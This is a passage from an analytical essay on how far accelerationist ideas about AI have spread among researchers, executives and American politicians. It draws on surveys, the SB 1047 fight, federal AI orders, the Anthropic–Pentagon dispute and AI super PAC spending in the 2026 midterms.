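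Citation Needed dismisses both effective altruism and e/acc as a thin layer of philosophy over the industry's old impulses. This is largely true of e/acc's beliefs, but it underrates the importance of the name. Andreessen had complained about stagnation in 2020 without starting a movement. "E/acc" was short enough to put in a profile, so supporters who had never met could recognise one another, and Raimondo could warn against the movement by name.

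The word "decel" may have mattered more. Before 2022, people in the industry could disagree about how much testing an AI system needed without joining a side. Once people applied "decel" to everyone from supporters of safety tests to those who wanted to ban large models, an engineer who asked for another month of testing risked sounding like an enemy of progress.

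## Who holds accelerationist views of AI now

Most AI researchers are not accelerationists, though the word "decel" may have made caution embarrassing. In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked several thousand researchers whether AI development should go as quickly as possible. Only 29 per cent agreed and about 40 per cent disagreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

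Counting accelerationists directly is harder because effective accelerationism has no membership list, anyone can put "e/acc" in a profile, and some of Beff Jezos's followers are surely critics. Searching for the word "accelerationism" doesn't help much either. The latest posts under that term from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, are about neo-Nazi fitness clubs and militants' reactions to the Iran War.

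### What researchers think about speed and risk

The UCL team emailed its survey to 99,516 randomly chosen authors of recent AI papers (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). About 7.6 per cent started the questionnaire, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. More than three quarters of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion inside OpenAI or Anthropic. They also answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before replying.

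In *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a survey of researchers by UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 51 per cent of respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. The paper lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI as quickly as possible. Land and Verdon also hold both views, but the survey can't show whether one leads to the other, and it let respondents decide what "AGI" meant.

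The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people answered. The most common worries were malicious use, misuse and misinformation, at about 10 per cent each. Another 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and 4 per cent named alignment and control. Only 1 per cent, or about 37 people, were most worried that progress might stall or pause, which is accelerationists' main fear.

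Each person could name only one worry, so O'Donovan and colleagues go too far in treating the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the AI safety movement. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction may still think more often about fraud. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the 2023 survey because its questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. Both surveys can be right, since one measured how likely respondents thought a disaster was and the other measured what worried respondents most.

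Other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise also found plenty of enthusiasm for AI but much less for developing it at unrestricted speed. In one, 77 per cent of 475 members of a leading AI association prioritised an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI. In another, by the Pew Research Center, 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. In a third, of 2,352 AI scientists, 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, twice as many as were simply positive.

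Nearly a quarter of the UCL answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse, a result that suits the accelerationists. Karanam notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this matches techno-optimists' calls to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. But people blamed the users of a technology long before e/acc existed, and two thirds of the same respondents thought the creators of AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects.

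### Inside the companies

Technology managers seem to be in more of a hurry than researchers. In a March 2026 poll published in EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), 85 per cent of technology leaders put getting to market quickly ahead of exhaustively vetting their AI. They also reported that 52 per cent of their departments' AI projects had no formal approval or oversight. But few businesses vet anything exhaustively, and EY, a consultancy, sells advice on overseeing AI. A manager may also want to release a product before a rival without having any view about the pace of AI as a whole.

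Ordinary employees' views are harder to determine. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) describes "a workforce splitting in two", but the survey is about how people feel at work, and someone who fears for their job may still want AI to cure cancer quickly.

The clearest sign that accelerationists haven't won over the laboratories is a July 2026 letter in which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The signatories chose themselves and are a small part of those companies' combined workforce, and they didn't ask anyone to use the tools yet. Still, a convinced accelerationist wouldn't want the government to have them. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans say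 AI is developing too fast.

Their employers have been moving in the other direction, at least in print. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, compared two texts by each of seven AI executives and investors, published between 2017 and 2025. He labelled sentences that expressed great faith in technology, dismissed concerns about it, or did the opposite. He then counted them per thousand words and gave the strongest kinds double weight:

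score = points for faith in technology − points against

For example, suppose a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that call technology the engine of progress (weight 2) and four that put efficiency first (weight 1). That is three and two sentences per 1,000 words, so the essay gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points, minus the total for its critical sentences.

Five of the seven scored higher in their later text. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote "Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI" in 2020 and an article about "a golden age of innovation" in 2025. Only Mustafa Suleyman's score fell after ChatGPT came out. In ten of the 14 texts, the writer both promised an almost utopian future and called technology the main or inevitable driver of progress. Thirteen of the texts acknowledged risks but offered a technical fix or some other reassurance, while Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged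 no risks.

Two texts per person is very little evidence. Both of Andreessen's date from 2023. Amodei's were remarks about a safety policy and an essay about AI's benefits, so the change of subject could explain his higher score. Pérez-Urbina also left out social media posts, where e/acc spread. Faith in technology is also broader than wanting AI to develop faster.

Pérez-Urbina notes that 18 of the 19 executives and investors he considered didn't sign the March 2023 letter asking for a pause, and takes this as a sign that they had broken with the safety movement. But a person can fear AI and still think a pause would fail, and Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction risk two months later.

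He attributes the growing enthusiasm mainly to technical breakthroughs, money, competition with China and the Trump administration's support. He adds that some executives were pushing back against the safety warnings of 2023. E/acc may have helped them do so, since it gave them a vocabulary for dismissing their critics, but the other causes would have been powerful without it.

### Whether effective accelerationism faded or won

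Some people who watched e/acc grow now think it is dead. They hear little about it on Twitter or popular technology podcasts. They argue that believing in AI still set a person apart in the summer of 2024, but no longer does because everyone now agrees that AI matters. AI has also brought fears about jobs and a flood of mediocre apps, which make it harder to romanticize, and a friendlier government has given the movement less to oppose.

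This is an impression, not based on any count of posts or profiles. Verdon was still defending e/acc in 2026, in his podcast debate with Buterin. But the explanation is plausible, because much of e/acc's appeal was that it made engineers feel like heroes in an argument they were losing.

Others think accelerationism's assumptions became so ordinary that nobody needs the name. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses two essays that present AGI as the next in a series of historical ages. It argues that this makes the choices of particular companies and investors look like a historical logic that "no one chose and no one can reasonably oppose". Land describes capital in much the same way, and roon describes the organisations that bet on AI similarly.

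The UCL team asked its questions only once, though, and showing that these assumptions *became* ordinary would require answers to the same questions from before 2022. Some of the assumptions are clearly older than that. Shanahan and Singler quote the historian Fred Turner, who said in 2017 that accelerationism in Silicon Valley was part of a wider movement whose members thought good technology would make conventional politics unnecessary.

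The two readings are compatible, because people can stop using a name while the ideas behind it spread. But many of e/acc's opponents share the idea with the most support in the surveys, that AGI is inevitable. Among the researchers who answered, more oppose than support the belief that sets e/acc apart, that faster is better.

### Nick Land in San Francisco

Land has become better known while e/acc has faded. Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* lists signs of this from late 2025, including articles in the Financial Times, Compact and Tablet, and a book of his blog posts from the right-wing publisher Passage Press. Television host Tucker Carlson also spent almost half an hour discussing Land's ideas with Conrad Flynn, an amateur theologian. In June 2026, the magazine Aeon published *The no-human future*, by a philosopher who had written a book on Land the year before.

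However, people who hear about Land's ideas don't necessarily agree with them. Flynn summarised Land's position as "We are building the demons from the Book of Revelation with A.I.", which probably persuaded few of Carlson's viewers to support it.

The best evidence that people in the AI industry admire Land is The New Yorker's account of an evening in early 2026, when about a hundred people came to a San Francisco mansion to hear him speak. It was his first public appearance in America since 2016. David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, hosted the event, and the founder of an AI-run hedge fund paid for Land's flight. Yarvin joined Land on stage. Many of the people who gathered around Land afterwards said they worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Midjourney.

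The evening does show that Land has become respectable. In 2016, speakers withdrew from a technology conference because Yarvin was on the programme. Wolf Tivy, who organised Land's event, told the magazine's reporter that five years earlier he would have thrown her out, but "Now everything's different." Employees of leading AI companies told a journalist where they worked, so they probably did not expect trouble for attending.

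The gathering can't show how many people at those companies agree with Land, because the guests had chosen to come and nobody counted how many worked on AI. There were also fewer than a tenth as many guests as signatures on the July letter. The guests didn't sound like converts, either. They asked what the point of politics or having children was if humanity was doomed, and the reporter was struck by how unsure they seemed about the world they were building. Grimes told Land she felt "an incredible urge to make it stop".

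Even the speakers sounded less certain than their reputations suggest. Land, who once predicted a runaway process that would leave nothing human, said that "muddling through is the world that we are now living in". The podcaster Justin Murphy, who had hosted an event for Yarvin in 2020, said the night proved that "the Dark Enlightenment is over", because so much of what its followers wanted had already happened.

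### Whether accelerationists and doomers share a root

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI's social harms, and Émile Torres think that accelerationists and AI safety advocates come from the same family. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL:

- transhumanism, which aims to improve human bodies and minds through technology
- extropianism, its optimistic offshoot of the 1990s
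- singularitarianism, whose followers expect runaway AI and want to bring it about
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading minds through space
- rationalism, meaning the community around LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the distant future

*Whose Safety?* (2026) restates Gebru and Torres's argument. They trace the movements to a second wave of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock. They also think the movements share the belief that AGI will lead to either utopia or apocalypse. Fear of the apocalypse therefore drives believers to build AGI themselves, before somebody less careful does.

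This is a good description of how some AI companies began, including OpenAI by Musk's account. The UCL survey also offers some support. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than sceptics to want fast development. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, though only 5 per cent did so, compared with 1 per cent of sceptics.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports the main objections to the accusation of a corrupt ideology. Alignment researchers call it unfair. Other critics say that it conflates separate ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people working on it believe. The example of Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Verdon borrowed, supports this last point. He was a committed eugenicist, but his mathematics is still correct.

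The thesis also groups together people who want opposite things. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) interprets Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is "a form of murder" as a longtermist obligation. But Andreessen meant dangers that kill people now, and many longtermists would accept a delay to make the distant future safer.

The acronym fits Verdon fairly well because he hopes for expansion into space and for intelligence that is no longer biological. Land is a poor fit because he came to machine intelligence through Deleuze, Guattari and Marx, whose ideas aren't part of the bundle. Yoshua Bengio doesn't fit either, since he worked on machine learning for decades before he began to warn about it.

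A group's intellectual ancestry is almost useless for predicting its views on regulation. Bristow and colleagues find that researchers who study AI's present harms and those who fear a future catastrophe support many of the same rules. Effective accelerationists oppose most of them. *Whose Safety?* accuses the safety field of not treating racism as serious enough to address. If true, this is a fair criticism of the field's priorities, but checking it requires looking at what safety researchers work on now, not at their intellectual ancestry.

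### Which ideas have lasted

The table lists the main ideas in order of apparent support. Where no survey exists, the ranking is a judgement based on who has publicly expressed the idea.

| Idea | Standing in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is inevitable | Widely repeated | 51% of researchers in 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) |
| Technology drives progress and will bring a near-utopia | Widely repeated by executives | Ten of 14 texts (Pérez-Urbina) |
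| AI should advance as quickly as possible | A large minority of researchers | 29% for, about 40% against (Tech Brew) |
| Forecasts about AI can make themselves true | Common in AI circles, mostly without the CCRU's occultism | Experiments on training data |
| Capital is an intelligence that will discard people | Small groups, with growing attention | Land's reception in San Francisco (The New Yorker) |
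| Company-like states should replace democracy | Small groups with some powerful admirers | Yarvin's readers in technology and politics |
| Machines should succeed humanity | Small groups, some of them influential | Public statements, but no survey |
| Defensive technology should come first (d/acc) | Small groups with some funding | Buterin's projects and a start-up programme |
| The laws of physics favour acceleration | Verdon and a few followers | Andreessen left it out of his manifesto |
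| Technology should serve a society after capitalism | Survives without the accelerationist name | Srnicek and Williams dropped the word by 2015 |
| Intensifying capitalism is the way out of it | Almost gone | Noys found very few such accelerationists in 2025 |
| Runaway growth would arrive by 2012 | Gone | The date passed |

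## Accelerationist arguments in AI law and elections

Only a minority of researchers want AI to advance as quickly as possible, but the idea has had powerful supporters in American politics. Since 2024, these supporters have helped defeat a California safety bill, welcomed a president who scrapped federal safety rules, and spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, though they also lost a Senate vote by 99 to 1.

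Some of these people took ideas from effective accelerationism. But investors in AI also want to make money, the government wants to stay ahead of China, and American libertarians have opposed rules for new technology for decades. Any of these motives could lead to the same policies without influence from Land or Verdon.

### The campaign against California's bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report dangerous incidents and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

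Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen runs with Ben Horowitz, was among the bill's loudest opponents. It argued that the law should punish people who misuse AI, not regulate how models are developed. It also said that the bill would hurt start-ups and discourage developers from publishing models for others to adapt, because developers cannot foresee how other people will use them.

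The last argument had some merit, since a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener changed the bill so that the shutdown rule covered only copies under the developer's control. The argument about start-ups was weaker because few start-ups can spend $100 million on training one model. Some opponents also warned that founders could go to prison. An early draft did make it perjury to lie to the state about safety, but Wiener removed that provision in August.

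Alliance for the Future, a small lobbying group with e/acc sympathies, also campaigned against the bill. But the arguments that had influence in Sacramento were much more conventional, and none involved thermodynamics or the future of intelligence. Andreessen Horowitz also had money at stake because it had invested in Mistral, a French company that publishes its models.

Commercial interest doesn't explain everyone's position. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but Elon Musk supported it even though it would have covered his company, xAI. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

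The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### A new president

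Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. They complained about the Biden administration's treatment of AI and cryptocurrency, but Andreessen said the final straw was a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, such as increases in the value of unsold shares. The Republican platform promised to repeal Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

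Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. On 23 January 2025 he signed another order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to undo any actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The new order says that AI should promote "human flourishing" and be free of "engineered social agendas". The second phrase comes from a conservative complaint, unrelated to accelerationism, that chatbots were too left-wing.

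Vice President J. D. Vance explained the policy at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned governments to ask whether safety rules requested by a big company would protect the public or the company. Andreessen and Verdon had been making the same argument since 2023, but economists have worried about established firms writing their own regulations for much longer. Vance, a former venture capitalist, also promised that AI would make workers more productive rather than replace them, whereas Land expects AI to replace them.

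The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its three parts cover speeding up innovation, building data centres and power stations, and selling American AI abroad. It proposes to steer federal money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules. But unlike Verdon's *Notes*, it also calls for research into how AI models work and how to control them, government tests of whether models could help someone make weapons, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA.

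The people who shaped the policy are better evidence of a link than its text. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been Peter Thiel's chief of staff. David Sacks, an investor and podcaster, became the president's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Yet someone can want faster AI and reject nearly everything else in accelerationist philosophy. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the plan, later told a Harvard audience that he despised the belief that machines will sideline people.

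### The vote of 99 to 1

By 2025 state legislatures were considering hundreds of AI bills, and the industry wanted Congress to stop them through preemption, a federal rule that overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. In May the House passed a huge tax and spending bill with a short clause barring states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. The clause did not replace those laws with federal safety rules.

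The idea of a moratorium on AI rules came from libertarian policy analysts. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had been arguing for "permissionless innovation" for a decade, proposed one in 2024 so that lawmakers could learn about the technology first. Congress had set a precedent in 1998 by barring new state taxes on internet access. Older libertarian thinking therefore explains a policy that people might otherwise credit to e/acc.

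In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband to give states a financial reason to comply. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against imitating musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, but she withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole clause.

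The figure exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. But Republicans were split. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the clause. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill in the House, said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had. Populists such as Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, distrusted technology companies, and other conservatives thought Washington shouldn't tell states what to do.

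Vance had tried to keep the two sides united. At a conference organised by Andreessen Horowitz in March 2025, he called himself "a proud member of both tribes", the techno-optimists and the populists.

### The order against state laws

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed again. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose some broadband money. He also asked for a draft federal law that would override state AI rules but leave states free to protect children and decide where data centres could go.

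The order's main argument was that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and hurt start-ups most. Complying with many different laws does cost money. Even a strict national standard would solve that problem, but the order called for one that was "minimally burdensome". An order also can't set aside a state law; only Congress, the courts or a regulator acting within its powers can.

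Leicht's spring 2026 essay *Failing the Future* calls a moratorium with no federal rules behind it "empty" preemption. Leicht wants the accelerationists to survive politically. He thinks they had reached a stalemate, with neither a moratorium nor substantial federal regulation, and that their position would weaken over time. Because they argued only about whether to regulate, they had little influence on how. If an accident or a frightening poll forced Congress to act, politicians would use other people's proposals.

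He advises backing a substantive bill after the midterms, with help for workers and outside oversight of AI companies, so that moderate politicians would have something to defend in the 2028 primaries. Many people who fear AI would accept such a bill, as he intends. But accelerationists would have to give up their central demand because of a prediction about 2028, and their main funders had shown little interest.

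By then the White House had begun to talk about a "national framework", but it also kept pressing individual states. It asked Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill that would have made AI companies more transparent. Fiefia refused and campaigned against technology money. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June that he had won his race for the state Senate and planned to keep working on AI policy.

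### The dispute with Anthropic

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic began over a military contract. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed the company to remove restrictions on how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security, and federal agencies stopped using its models.

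A federal judge, Rita Lin, permanently blocked the designation on 27 August. According to a CNN report quoted by the military blogger CDR Salamander in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), she found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against Anthropic. The government had also given the company no chance to respond before acting. Salamander warns that few firsthand accounts of the dispute exist and that the reports conflict in places.

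The victory in court didn't restore Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, confirmed that 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

Leicht says the accelerationists' political fighters took the Pentagon's side in this dispute. But it is hard to see how the ban sped up AI progress. It took one of the best American models away from soldiers and officials, which should bother anyone worried about China. It also showed other companies that the government might punish them over a contract, which should bother a libertarian. The simplest explanation for the ban is that the Pentagon wanted to decide how to use what it had bought.

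### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and other leading figures in AI warned about its dangers, and some called for slower development. The White House responded with a public campaign against "doomers". The Pentagon technology office posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) also quotes Trump telling Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax."

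This campaign is the best evidence that e/acc affected the government. In 2022, when few politicians had heard of effective altruists, e/acc's founders chose them as opponents and mocked them. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes federal officials doing much the same. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Trump's allies also tried to make Amodei the face of "doomerism".

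Yet the officials could have turned against effective altruism without e/acc. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm" the armed forces, a complaint about the Anthropic contract. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of the movement's members leaned left, so it was an easy target for a Republican government. Forlini also attributes the campaign to the administration's fears of falling behind China and of a slowdown bringing down a stock market that AI companies had driven up.

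Trump's argument also contradicts Land's. Land expects advanced AI to escape human control and makes that prospect sound attractive, but Trump calls the danger a hoax, so he doesn't need Land's philosophy.

### From artificial to super intelligence

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* that he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. A week later he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House presented as the start of an era (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). In October he called people who still used the old term the enemy. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* that the order binds only federal agencies.

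Trump continued to promote AI after his party lost the midterm elections on 3 November. Three days later he praised the "riches" that AI would bring (Porter, *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*, 2026). The same day he said that he fully supported the development of "superintelligence" and would work with interested American states, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (*Трамп заявил, что полностью поддерживает развитие "сверхинтеллекта" в США*, 2026). At the end of the month he announced that the term "super intelligence" would be mandatory in the United States, according to Sputnik, another Russian state outlet (*Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*, 2026).

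Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, interprets Trump's term as the language of a technological elite that treats AI as a rival to human intelligence rather than a tool. The term resembles "superintelligence", but Trump applies it to AI that already exists, while safety researchers mean a future system. If the government uses his term for every chatbot, a proposal to delay superintelligence sounds like a proposal to ban the software on people's phones. This confusion would help opponents of regulation more than any argument from Land, whether or not Trump intended it.

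By late 2026 the White House had moved from talking about opportunity to attacking people who talked about risk. It had also refused a request for caution from the heads of two leading AI companies, so it was not simply doing whatever the AI industry wanted.

### The money behind Leading the Future

AI industry supporters of light regulation launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) described the group's purpose as electing "pro-AI" candidates and quashing "a philosophical debate" about whether AI might overpower humanity.

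Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna were also major donors, and Joe Lonsdale, who had interviewed Verdon in *Accelerate or Die!*, was another backer. In April 2026 the group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) gave a lower figure of $75 million and reported that $23.5 million had already been spent on dozens of races.

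A second network, Public First, formed to oppose it. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines", but Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections. Both networks say they accept some rules for AI and want to protect children online. They mainly disagree over how far federal law should override state law.

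Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to defeat a few critics and frighten the rest of Congress. Fairshake also backs many candidates who are certain to win, which makes its record look better. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 of the 2026 races in which they were the favourites, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones.

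The advertisements rarely made an accelerationist argument. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) notes that the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, only technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won his primary. The donors evidently didn't expect the arguments in Andreessen's manifesto to persuade voters, though they may have believed all of them.

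### Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first big target. Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, had helped write the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan.

The group spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was over 40 per cent of everything they spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

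Bores's defeat was a poor test of whether money can stop AI regulation, because his side spent nearly twice as much and the winner also supported safety measures. A critic told Axios that Leading the Future's failure to celebrate suggested it knew it hadn't caused the defeat. In the spring, Leicht had written that Bores might lose and people would still argue about why. A super PAC that wants to frighten politicians needs defeats with an obvious cause. The attacks instead made Bores better known and showed other candidates that opposing the accelerationists could bring them publicity and money.

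### The November results

After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The network's largest investment in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican whose Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money behind her at nearly $4.1 million. In North Carolina, Leading the Future helped Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary, but she lost in November after a group that favours stronger rules spent $612,000 against her.

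White found that crypto and AI groups had together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio. Candidates backed by advocates of AI regulation also lost. Public First had spent $960,000 on a Republican in an Alabama primary, and he lost the general election to Shomari Figures, a Democrat. Public First also opposed a sitting Republican in Colorado, and its side won.

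These results don't show that voters punished candidates for being backed by AI money. Most of the Republicans supported by either network lost, but Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, and the president's party usually does badly in midterms. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in important races. That is plausible in South Carolina, where that anger was part of the campaign, but vote totals alone can't separate its effect from that of Trump's unpopularity.

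AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress over the election cycle. One of them, Leading the Future, had just over $20 million left. Even Altman, whose company's president was one of that PAC's main donors, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### What voters want

The donors' main problem was public opinion. Fortune reported that 64 per cent of Americans say AI is developing too fast. Sledge describes a bipartisan backlash and growing outrage over data centres and the threat to jobs. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

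On the day of the midterms, voters also sided against AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Opponents of data centres commonly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Voters with these concerns may have no opinion about superintelligence, but their votes have a similar effect on the industry because AI companies need data centres. Nothing in Land's theory suggests that local concerns like these might slow capital down.

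Polls and ballots can exaggerate how much people care. Many Americans who think AI is moving too fast use it every week, and voters often choose candidates for other reasons. Still, these figures don't show a demand for acceleration, so any elected officials who favour it must have reasons other than public demand.

### Europe and China

E/acc has little following in European governments. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's proposed threshold. Yet in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by more than a year, after companies and several governments complained about costs and competitiveness. The United States could also have loosened its rules without the influence of accelerationist philosophy.

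China's government wants AI used throughout the economy, and in 2025 it set a target of 90 per cent adoption by 2030 for certain AI applications. But it also requires companies to submit public chatbots to a security assessment, register them and, since September 2025, label AI-generated content. Much of this is censorship, which a democracy shouldn't copy. Still, China's companies have caught up quickly under heavier supervision than most American ones face, which weakens the claim that any American safety rule would hand victory to China.

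The American government hasn't consistently put the race with China first, either. On 8 December 2025, three days before the order against state laws, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Sacks had argued that such sales would keep China dependent on American technology. He may have been right, but the sales certainly benefited Nvidia, and they also gave Chinese companies more of the computing power they lacked.

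### What would show that philosophy mattered

Each explanation fits some of these decisions and has trouble with others.

| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | Investors' campaign against SB 1047, chip sales to China | Musk's support for SB 1047, the rejection of Altman's and Amodei's warnings |
| Competition with China | The Action Plan, Vance's speech, the Gober advertisement | Chip sales to China, the ban on Anthropic |
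| Older libertarianism | The proposed ten-year moratorium | Overriding the states, punishing a company over its contract terms |
| Accelerationist philosophy | The attacks on effective altruists and "doomers" | Trump's denial that AI could take over, the safety research in the Action Plan |

To show that philosophy made a difference, one would need a decision that the other three factors can't explain, such as an official pushing for faster AI even though it would cost donors money, lose votes and help China. Alternatively, a draft of an order might contain an argument found only in accelerationist writing, such as Verdon's appeal to the laws of physics. It would also help if someone involved testified that they had favoured regulation until they read the *Notes* or Andreessen's manifesto.

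Andreessen's $25 million comes closest to showing that accelerationist ideas influenced election spending. He had publicly called himself an accelerationist and described slowing AI as a form of murder before he paid to defeat people who wanted to regulate it. But he also owns part of a firm that profits from AI, and he was already complaining about stagnation in 2020. He would probably have given the money even if Verdon had never promoted accelerationism on Twitter.

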